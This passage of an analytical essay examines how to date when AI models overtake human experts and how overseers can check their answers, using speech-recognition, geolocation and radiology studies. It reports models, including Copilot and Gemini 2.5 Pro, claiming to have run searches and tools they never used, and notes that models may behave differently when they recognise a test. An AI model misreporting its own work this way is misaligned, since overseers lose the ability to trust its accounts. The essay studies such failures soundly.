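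Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data. Microsoft's system did have a lower error rate on those speakers (5.9 per cent) than on the other four (7.5 per cent). But Stolcke and Droppo found almost the same difference for human transcribers (6.0 against 7.7 per cent), who had not trained on the speakers' voices. The four new speakers were probably harder to understand, although four is a very small sample.

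*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) later showed a clearer machine lead, after a linguist corrected the reference transcripts and the researchers changed some of the scoring rules. Under the new scoring, a newer IBM system's error rate fell from the published 4.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent, while the two best commercial human transcription services had 4.3 and 4.8 per cent. The linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but not the machines' while making corrections, which should have favoured the humans if it favoured anyone.

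| Year | System | Human baseline | System's errors on Switchboard | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft | Ordinary professional work | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| March 2017 | IBM | Best of three careful transcribers | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | The same figure from IBM | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 2022, corrected answers | IBM | Two best commercial services | 2.3% | 4.3–4.8% |

Microsoft's 2016 claim holds up fairly well if it means that the system tied with ordinary professional transcribers, which is how Xiong, Droppo and colleagues described their baseline. It was wrong if it meant that the system matched the best human transcribers, especially on CallHome, where it made over 60 per cent more errors than IBM's best transcriber. A fair range for Switchboard would be 2016 to 2022, from the first tie with routine work to a clear lead over commercial services. Even the 2022 result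 has weaknesses, because the IBM system received recordings already divided into utterances and its developers had tuned it on the test set.

### Prompts, new releases and practice

The date at which a model appears to overtake experts can depend on the prompt. In one informal test, OpenAI's o3 located three of five photographs with the prompt "This picture was taken" and none with "Here is a picture". Neither prompt asks for a location, so o3 may have failed with the second only because it didn't try. Five photographs is a small sample, but the tester saw a similar pattern in a smaller model, o4-mini, after trying seven prompts five times on each photograph.

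Tools can also affect how well a model performs. Postma and Ramalho report that Bellingcat is developing skills and tools for AI agents, and that preliminary tests suggest they improve geolocation. A better prompt or tool next year may show that today's models had already surpassed experts. Testers should therefore run older models again whenever elicitation improves.

This is only possible if the older models are still available. Bellingcat's 2025 tests show what can happen when they aren't. In June it tried 20 models and tools on 25 of its own holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. In August it added four newer ones and dropped five photographs that it had published in the meantime. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a repost of Bellingcat's article, Google's AI Mode had the highest score on a scale from 0 to 10, and the new GPT-5 was well behind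 o4-mini-high, even in its "Thinking" mode.

Most of the older models placed a beach in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in the right country but the wrong town, while GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed it in France. With only 20 photographs, some of the changes in ranking could be chance, but newer models are clearly not always better at geolocation. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI stopped letting users select o4-mini-high, so the best OpenAI model they could use was worse than before. Testers should therefore report separately when a model first passed the experts and whether any currently available model does.

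Bellingcat's third round, in October 2026, isn't directly comparable with the earlier rounds because it used new and harder photographs and scored the answers by distance. Postma and Ramalho concluded that models had improved markedly. That is probably right, but the size of the improvement is unknown. Their article also gives the June 2025 winner as "GPT 4o-mini", which is a different model from o4-mini-high. A record kept for years should include each model's exact version name with its results.

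Human experts also change. Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, told Georgia Tech that explaining guesses in writing and competing against models had improved Casapu's play and were good practice for the championship, though nobody measured the improvement. Casapu also thought that only a handful of players could still beat some of the top models, and that soon perhaps nobody would.

Catil reports that a new world champion was crowned in Berlin in September 2026, so "better than the world champion" now refers to a different person. Reports of a human baseline should give the experts' names, or at least their ranks, and the date of the test. If experts have since begun to practise with models, some should take the test again. The 151 km median that Anthropic used as a proxy in 2026 came from duels played in 2023, and Champion Division players may have improved since.

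### When a score understates or overstates ability

A correct answer shows that a model can solve that case, unless it came from a lucky guess, a leak or a shortcut. A wrong or missing answer is weaker evidence that it can't, because the prompt may have been poor, or the model may have run out of steps or refused. A measured score is therefore usually a lower bound on what a model can do. In the informal test of prompts, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it should not give identifying information, so some of its missing answers may have been refusals. In Bellingcat's latest round, Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one photograph.

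People's test scores are also only a lower bound on their ability, as IBM showed when it measured far fewer errors with more careful transcribers. Because both scores are lower bounds, the gap between them can overstate or understate the true gap. A tester who improves only the model's elicitation will date the crossing earlier, and one who improves only the experts' conditions will date it later.

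A score can also be too high. Leaked answers and shortcuts are the most obvious causes, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Picking the prompt that scores best on the test images also inflates the score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and chance shifts each one's average score independently, with a standard deviation of 50 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 77 points too high on average. In the invented example, that would be enough to turn the month 12 model's 50-point deficit against the top expert into a lead. Choosing the prompt on separate practice images removes this bias.

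A tester could reasonably report two scores for each model, one with a fixed, simple prompt and one with the best prompt and tools found on the practice images. The first score makes successive models easier to compare, and the second better indicates when the ability first existed.

### When a test no longer separates models or people

A test is saturated when the best scores are so close together, or so close to the maximum, that the remaining differences are mostly noise. Errors in the answer key make a test saturate sooner. On Switchboard, correcting the reference transcripts alone cut the IBM system's error rate from 4.4 to 2.7 per cent, so more than a third of its apparent errors came from the transcripts.

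ImageNet had the same problem. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new human labels for the test images and found that recent models had improved much less than the original labels suggested. Some models even predicted the new labels better than the original labels did.

The tester should first examine the cases that the best models still get wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) did this for ImageNet with expert reviewers, and merged overlapping categories so that the remaining errors would be real. The reviewers should not know whether an answer came from a person or a model. Shankar and colleagues, for example, mixed the models' answers with the people's before reviewing them. The tester should then rescore every model and person, including the original human experts.

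Part of the corrected test may still separate people from models. Shankar and colleagues found that at least one person scored above 99 per cent on ImageNet's everyday objects, while the best model scored 95 per cent. The people's mistakes were concentrated on animals, especially dogs. A different scoring method can also help, as Bellingcat's logarithmic score does when most guesses are already close.

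If none of this is enough, the tester needs harder images. Some of the old models should take the new test too, to connect the two sets of results. The experts must also take it, because the new images may be harder for models than for people. For example, a model's average might fall from 4,400 points on the old photographs to 3,900 on the new ones, while the experts' average falls by only 200. ImageNetV2 lowered every model's score by at least five percentage points but hardly changed people's scores.

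The harder test is fairer if its designers choose difficult kinds of image in advance, such as rural roads without signs, and sample from them without looking at anybody's answers. If they instead pick images that the current best model gets wrong, that model will score zero, even if experts find those images no harder than any others. Later models that share its weaknesses will also look worse than they are.

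## Whether a model's explanation lets a person check it

A test score gives the share of past answers that a model got right, but an overseer often has to decide whether to accept one new answer. If the model supplies a reasoning chain, the overseer can at least check the evidence in it. How much this helps depends on three properties:

- An explanation is true if the features it mentions are in the image.
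- It is relevant if those features support the answer.
- It is faithful if those features are what led the model to the answer.

Georgia Tech describes how Casapu, the 2025 world champion, located a picture of a road. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the location to northern Portugal or Galicia, in Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly chose Galicia.

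Suppose a model wrote the same explanation but had actually recognised the road from a captioned photograph in its training data. The explanation would be true and relevant but not faithful. Anyone who found the house, the trees and the signposts in the image, and looked up where such signposts are used, would still have good reason to believe the answer. But an overseer would wrongly expect the model to do well on other pictures with signposts, when it does well only on roads it has seen before.

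### Removing the evidence

Testers can check whether an explanation is faithful by removing the evidence it cites and asking the model again. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, tried this on a street scene in Columbus, Ohio. The model's explanation relied mainly on the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci shops. When the researchers edited out the Tiffany shopfront, the model still answered Columbus and cited other features instead.

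So the model didn't need the shopfront, even though its explanation had presented it as a main clue. The original explanation may still have been faithful, because the model could have relied on the shopfront when it was visible and used other clues once it was gone, as a person might. Adding a false sign that named a José Martí plaza did change the answer, to Coral Gables in Florida.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied the same idea to 5,307 pairs of everyday images that differed by one removed object. For each pair, the researchers measured how far removing the object shifted the model's probabilities for the possible answers. If three answers go from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to 40, 50 and 10, the shift is 30 points. They then checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should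 mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

The eight open models they tested did this only weakly. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the correlation between shifts and mentions averaged 0.30 on one set of questions and 0.26 on the other. When they reasoned step by step before answering, it was 0.20 and 0.13. Some of the weakness comes from the method, since a manual check found faults in about 12 per cent of the edits or their descriptions. Still, the results give little reason to assume that reasoning is more faithful when written before an answer than after it.

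### How GeoRC grades reasoning chains

Talreja and colleagues built GeoRC to compare models' reasoning chains with 800 that three experts wrote for 500 scenes. All three experts covered the same 150 of these scenes, so their chains for those scenes can also be compared with one another. The experts were instructed to describe features so that a non-expert could find them, for example by giving a bollard's shape and black cap instead of just calling it Austrian.

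To grade a chain, a small language model compares each of its points with the whole of an expert's chain and gives a score for how well they match. Precision is the average score of the model's points, and recall is the average score of the expert's points when the comparison runs the other way. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model makes five points and an expert makes four, and two of the model's points exactly match the expert's. Precision is 40 per cent, recall is 50 per cent and F1 is about 44 per cent.

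| Source of the reasoning chain | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the expert's own chain | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
| Another expert | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 |
| Text model told the location, no image | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 |
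| Expert's chain for a different place | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

(F1 is calculated for each chain and then averaged, so it doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

The text model scored 18 from knowing the location alone, because many scenes in a country share the same road markings, poles and plants. The small open-weight models scored only slightly more, between 22 and 29. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since they had to work out the location and the text model didn't.

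The 13-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the experts is too large to be chance. The automatic grades differ from human grades by about 12 points on a typical chain, but these errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of chains. A more serious problem is that the experts shared two pages of guidelines on what to include, while the models got a short prompt, so some of the gap may reflect the instructions rather than how well the models saw the scene.

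GeoRC also measures only part of what an overseer needs. Talreja and colleagues used human graders' scores to choose the automatic method. These graders compared the image features mentioned in each chain and ignored the conclusions drawn from them. They counted two points as a match even if one chain described white outer road lines as typical of Africa and the other described them as typical of the Middle East. A high score is therefore some evidence that a chain is true, but weaker evidence that it is relevant and no evidence that it is faithful.

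### What goes wrong in the models' chains

Talreja and colleagues read through low-scoring chains and found four common kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | In a scene from India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a factory as a sugar plant in Egypt | True |
| Geographic misattribution | Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a roadside post in Czechia as a distinctively German design | Relevant |
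| Axiomatic irrelevance | Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds as consistent with Victoria, Australia | Relevant |
| False tool use | Gemini 2.5 Pro reported confirming a Ukrainian village on Google Maps, which it had no access to | Faithful |

Models also missed small details. The experts noticed black and yellow stripes on the ends of a bridge in Panama, and snow poles far down a road in Norway, but the models mentioned neither. This may be because some models shrink an image before processing it. When the researchers shrank one scene, Gemma 3 stopped citing an American stop sign, reported a red traffic bollard, and moved its guess from Vermont to the Cotswolds in England. People could still see the sign in the smaller image.

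A model that claims to have used tools it didn't use can make its answer look much better checked than it is. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test of Microsoft's Copilot on a news photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. Copilot reported reading the file's metadata, running three reverse image searches and checking US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The file was a screenshot with no such metadata. An overseer can catch such errors by comparing the explanation with a log of the tools the model used.

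Talreja and colleagues also found that models' chains of reasoning usually state a conclusion first and then list support for it. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that models are probably recognising a place implicitly and "then hunting for evidence to support that". He pointed out that the features models invent are often consistent with the correct location.

That consistency is better evidence for Hays's view than the order of the text. If the models had misread features and reasoned from them, they should often have reached wrong answers, so invented features that fit a correct answer are more likely to have come from the answer. The models may have written the location before the evidence because the prompt asked for that order, and a person can also name a place at once and explain it afterwards. Talreja and colleagues did not measure how often invented features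 fit correct answers, so Hays's view remains a plausible interpretation.

### Does GeoRC punish good evidence?

A model's explanation might include true and useful evidence that the experts left out, and it would lose points on GeoRC for doing so. Experts lose points in the same way when they are compared with one another, which is why they score only 57 rather than 100. This penalty can therefore explain the 13-point gap only if models include more of this extra evidence than another expert does.

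The best models come closest to the experts on precision. Gemini 3 Pro is only three points behind on precision but 27 behind on recall, so its main problem is leaving out evidence the experts mentioned. If models gave all the experts' evidence and added their own, only their precision would be lower.

The objection is stronger if a model uses different evidence from the experts. Suppose it makes five true and relevant points, and only one matches any of the expert's four. Its F1 would be about 22, close to the score of the text model that never saw the image. Talreja and colleagues think it unlikely that two entirely separate sets of true statements would lead to the same country, but here the sets overlap and the score is still very low.

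The researchers also tried a judge that could see the image and check each point against it. Its grades correlated less strongly with the human graders' (0.50) than the text-only judge's did (0.69). But the human graders were comparing each chain with an expert's, so this doesn't show that the image-based judge was worse at recognising true statements. A better test of the objection would be to give experts the models' unmatched points, without revealing who wrote them, and ask which are true and which help to locate the scene.

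A later system shows that a model can also raise its score by imitating experts. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave a model a library of rules taken from GeoGuessr champions' explanations, and reported an F1 of 60.3 on GeoRC. This is higher than the experts' agreement with one another, yet the system placed only 34 per cent of the scenes within 200 km. Its scores probably aren't comparable with those of Talreja and colleagues, since the same model without the rules reached 56.9, far above the best model in their results. But the 3.4-point gain from adding the rules is what we would expect from a score that rewards resemblance to experts. If a model surpassed the experts by using clues they don't know, those clues would not raise its score.

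### A correct answer with a weak explanation

When o3 correctly placed Kelsey Piper's beach picture at Marina State Beach, it cited tan sand, medium surf, a sparsely covered dune, an American-style kite and California's frequent winter cloud. These details may all be accurate, and they are some evidence for California. But o3 itself wrote that the sand matched "many California state-park beaches", so the explanation gives no reason to choose Marina over the others.

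Something else must have led to the exact beach. The model may have combined details it didn't report, recognised a beach it had seen in training, or guessed a well-known one and been lucky. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar problem with the featureless plain that o3 placed near the Texas–New Mexico border. When Scott Alexander asked how o3 knew the plain's elevation, it mainly cited the type of grass, the colour of the sky and how few places are that flat.

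An overseer who accepted only well-explained answers would have rejected both guesses, although the first was exactly right and the second was in the right region. This problem could grow as models improve, if they draw on many faint clues that are hard to put into words.

### GeoArena: which explanation do people prefer?

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoArena*, asked people to judge models' explanations without comparing them with an expert's. A user uploads a picture, two unnamed models explain where they think it was taken, and the user votes for one or declares a tie. Users are told to judge how clear and well grounded the reasoning is, and nobody needs to know the true location.

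Thousands of votes produced a rating for each of 17 models. If two models have ratings A and B, the expected share of votes for the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,320 points. The scale fixes GPT-4o at 1,000, so Gemini should win about 86 per cent of contests between the two. But the ratings are very uncertain, and Gemini's 95 per cent interval runs from 975 to 1,444.

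Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations did well in both the GeoArena votes and GeoRC, but the results for other models differed. GeoArena rated Gemma 3 12B at 1,087 and GPT-4.1 at 1,045, a difference well within the uncertainty. On GeoRC, GPT-4.1 scored highest of any model, while Gemma scored only seven points above the text model that was given no image. So people liked Gemma's explanations about as much as GPT-4.1's, even though Gemma's had far less in common with what experts see.

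Length may be part of the reason. Of the five style features Jia and colleagues examined, length was most strongly associated with winning votes, but longer chains did not score higher on GeoRC. Voters may prefer long explanations because they contain more evidence, or only because they look more thorough.

Experts reviewed 100 of the contests, using search engines and maps if they wished, and agreed with the original voter on 78 (a kappa of about 0.67, which corrects for chance agreement), so the votes aren't arbitrary. But a voter who doesn't know the place and doesn't look anything up can't tell whether a bollard is Austrian. The votes therefore mainly measure how convincing an explanation is, which is useful to a chatbot designer but can mislead an overseer. Comparing each vote with the true location would show how often people prefer the explanation for the less accurate guess.

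### Heat maps in radiology

A heat map colours the parts of a scan that apparently most influenced a model's answer. It is meant to show what produced the diagnosis, not to argue for it. Radiologists often find heat maps reassuring. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one said that a heat map boosted confidence "because I can see what it saw".

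That confidence is justified only if the map is faithful. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heat maps from medical vision-language models in three ways. Two tests measured how well the highlighted areas matched abnormalities marked by radiologists, one by comparison with randomly placed boxes and the other pixel by pixel. The third covered small patches of the image one at a time to see whether hiding a highlighted patch changed the model's output more than hiding other patches did. Every vision-language model failed at least one test. Specialised chest X-ray models passed all three, so the problem lies more with the vision-language models' heat maps than with heat maps in general.

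Even a specialised model's heat map needs careful interpretation. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, warns that heat maps can change with how an image is prepared, and can highlight areas that correlate with a diagnosis but aren't evidence of disease. A faithful map of such an area would still be useful, because it could expose a shortcut, such as relying on a hospital's text marker. But a map that highlights the right part of the lung shows only where the model found something, not whether what it found was good evidence of pneumonia.

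Marking the area seems to help people who are less practised at finding it. In a 2023 study, doctors in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays significantly better when AI advice came with such a mark, according to AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Radiologists' improvement was slight and not statistically significant.

### Written rationales in radiology

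A written rationale can give the reason that a heat map lacks, but a true rationale can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays and AI advice to 85 doctors and medical students. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the advice was wrong, correct explanations misled people into accepting it. In one case the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists had rated its explanation highly. People relied too much on the AI when they saw only written explanations, and adding a heat map reduced this.

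In a larger experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

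Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to judge the advice, but their figures only partly support this. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists with step-by-step explanations followed it 91 per cent of the time if the explanation was correct and 94 per cent if it was not, so they don't seem to have been responding to errors in the reasoning. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30 per cent of the time, about the same as the group with little or no explanation (31 per cent). Part of the gain may come from the step-by-step diagnoses being right more often (80 per cent against 75). The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for this, but not in one restricted to cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

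Expertise may help people resist a persuasive rationale for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study from August 2026 in which ten readers judged 100 chest cases with help from OpenAI models. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). If a reader would otherwise accept 40 per cent of incorrect suggestions, these ratios imply 53 per cent with better rationales and 26 per cent with greater expertise.

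In one case, the model wrongly suggested that a mass in a woman's chest wall was a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5 out of 5. Three of five readers had first given a wrong diagnosis, but all five gave the right one after seeing the model's output.

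The effect of expertise is uncertain because the study had only ten readers, and the more expert ones may have differed in other ways, such as how much they trusted AI. The study didn't randomise the quality of the rationales either. A wrong diagnosis may come with a good rationale because the disease looks like the correct one, and readers might have accepted that diagnosis without any rationale.

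### What an overseer may infer

The more often a model gives good explanations for wrong answers, the less a good explanation should raise an overseer's confidence. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and gives good explanations for 72 of the right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. A well-explained answer then has an 86 per cent chance of being right (72 out of 84), only slightly more than the 80 per cent for all answers. A poorly explained one has a 50 per cent chance (8 out of 16). If the model learned to write good explanations for 18 of its 20 wrong answers, a good explanation would be no evidence that an answer was right, because 90 per cent of both right and wrong answers would have one.

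An overseer can learn more by checking the evidence than by judging how good the explanation sounds. If the signposts are in the picture and Portugal doesn't use them, they are evidence against Portugal whether or not the model relied on them. The overseer should also look for evidence the model left out, since a list of true points in favour of Spain may omit a Portuguese number plate. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told Columbia Journalism Review that the value of a model's reasoning is in "a place or a clue you can go verify".

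A bad explanation is a reason to look for other evidence, but it isn't enough reason to reject an answer from a model with a strong record. If a cited feature isn't in the image, the overseer should discount it and see whether the remaining evidence still supports the answer. If the model reports a search it never ran, the overseer should also stop relying on its accounts of other checks and repeat any that matter.

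## What happens when less accurate people review a model

Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no cases, a human reviewer is right on 85 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.1425 + 0.0425 = 18.5 per cent

of cases. The model is wrong in only 23 per cent of these disagreements (0.0425 / 0.185). A reviewer who overrides the model every time they disagree replaces its answers with their own, so accuracy falls to 85 per cent. If the reviewer never overrides, accuracy stays at 95 per cent and the review has achieved nothing.

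### When overriding helps

Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy after review is

a + (1 − a) × c − a × s,

so review helps only if

c / s > a / (1 − a).

If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, review improves accuracy only when the share of errors the reviewer corrects (c) is more than 19 times the share of right answers they spoil (s), because the model gives 19 right answers for every error. A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the errors therefore lowers accuracy if they spoil more than about 2 per cent of the right answers. If the model improves to 99 per cent, that limit falls to 0.4 per cent.

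A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can meet this condition by knowing which of their own judgements to trust. Suppose the reviewer is right 98 per cent of the time on half the cases and 72 per cent on the other half, an average of 85. Overriding the model only in the first half raises accuracy there from 95 to 98 per cent, and overall accuracy to 96.5. This works only if the reviewer can tell which half a case belongs to.

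People and models tend to find some of the same cases hard, so their errors are rarely independent. In the table, the accuracies stay at 95 and 85 per cent and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Share of the model's errors that the reviewer also makes | Cases where they disagree | Model wrong when they disagree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 25% | 100% |
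| 15% (independent) | 18.5% | 23% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 14% | 14% | 96.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 94.4% |

As the overlap grows, the reviewer can catch fewer of the model's errors, and agreement becomes weaker evidence that the model is right. In the last row, every disagreement is the reviewer's mistake. Even with no overlap, the model is wrong in only a quarter of disagreements.

A geolocation question has many possible answers, so the reviewer and the model can both be wrong in different ways. A reviewer may rightly doubt the model's guess but replace it with a worse one.

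### Radiologists who saw an AI's answer

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether radiologists can choose well between their own judgement and an AI's. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They first released the study in 2023, and the AI is a specialised model from 2019.

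The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' readings would have given an AUC of 0.88. But seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved their accuracy.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped the radiologists when it was confident that a disease was absent, but hurt their performance when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues infer from the pattern of answers that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray.

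The second mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a fifth of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 50 per cent, while the AI puts it at 40. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the AI's lower figure should probably reduce the radiologist's estimate. But 40 per cent is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will raise the estimate instead. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it would rise to about 56 per cent.

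A panel of five chest specialists determined the correct answers in this experiment. The drawbacks of using a panel probably don't explain the result, because it was similar when the researchers used only cases where the panel's verdict was clear.

Radiologists can also trust an AI too much. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram findings. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the results.

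| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Review helps only if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 72% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. If the very experienced readers responded in the same way to an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would be right only about 80 per cent of the time. They might reject fewer suggestions once they knew how good the AI was, so the drop could be smaller. The suggestions in the study were also simulated, and were wrong far more often than a good model's should be.

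*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, from 2025, found a similar effect of experience. Nine readers each judged 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI marks. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a weak, bulging spot in an artery), the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

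A reviewer's confidence doesn't necessarily mean they checked carefully either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, it was often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Persuasive written rationales can increase this trust even when the AI's answer is wrong.

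### Combinations compared with the better of the two

To show that people improve on an AI's results, an experiment has to test the AI alone. Researchers often report that people do better with AI than without it, but the AI might have done better still without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, therefore collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

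They report differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination trailed it by 0.54.

Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the difference:

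| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review could stop helping at about the time a model overtakes its reviewers. But the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, so it can't establish the cause.

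People who are better than the AI don't necessarily benefit from using it either. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a study of bleeding inside the skull in which radiologists alone outperformed the AI alone. Using the AI to triage scans didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy or shorten their reporting time.

The pattern has continued with generative AI, which includes vision-language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers published by October 2026. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The papers also cover many kinds of task besides perceptual ones, and the researchers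 checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

The experiments had to be in peer-reviewed publications, so many probably used models well behind the best of late 2026. Better models would be harder for a person and a model together to beat, and the shortfall could grow unless reviewers also learn when to defer.

### Faces and brain aneurysms

Combining people's judgments with an algorithm's was more accurate than using either alone in a study of face recognition. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested how well people and algorithms could tell whether difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The 57 professional examiners had three months and could use their own tools. Their median AUC was 0.93, and the best algorithm's was 0.96. Averaging one examiner's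 ratings with that algorithm's scores raised the median to 1.0, which was higher than the median from averaging two examiners' ratings.

The examiners rated each pair of faces from −3 (confident that they were different people) to +3 (confident that they were the same person), without seeing the algorithm's scores. The researchers converted those scores to the same scale and averaged them with the examiners' ratings. If an examiner gave +1 and the algorithm −3, the average was −1, for different people. If the examiner gave +3 and the algorithm −1, the average was +1, for the same person. Averaging therefore favours the more confident rating, and no examiner has to judge how far to trust the algorithm or whether to override it.

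Averaging ratings works only if both sets are informative and their errors differ. Averaging an examiner's ratings with those of the weakest algorithm, which had an AUC of 0.68, did no better than the examiner alone.

A 2026 study of brain aneurysms is weaker evidence for human review than its publicity suggests. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that AI helps radiologists detect 39 per cent more aneurysms. But the radiologists read all 3,856 scans without seeing the AI's results. The 39 per cent is how many more they would have detected if they had accepted every genuine aneurysm that only the AI found.

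*AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct the main numbers. The AI and the radiologists found about 110 of the same aneurysms, the AI alone found another 55, and the radiologists alone found another 30. These add up to 195, the total implied by the published sensitivities of 84.6 per cent for the AI and 71.8 per cent for the radiologists. The total therefore seems to leave out aneurysms that both missed. If their misses were independent, there would be about 15 of these, and including them would make both sensitivities somewhat lower.

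The AI flagged 101 places that the radiologists had not, of which 55 were real aneurysms and 46 were false alarms, and a radiologist reviewing them would have to tell which were which. If the radiologist accepted 60 per cent of the real ones, the gain would be 24 per cent instead of 39. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, two readers did see an AI's marks, on a different kind of scan, but neither found significantly more aneurysms, and both took about 15 seconds longer per case. That study had only two readers and used another model, so it doesn't contradict the larger one, but it shows that reviewers may not achieve the gain that an AI's flags make possible.

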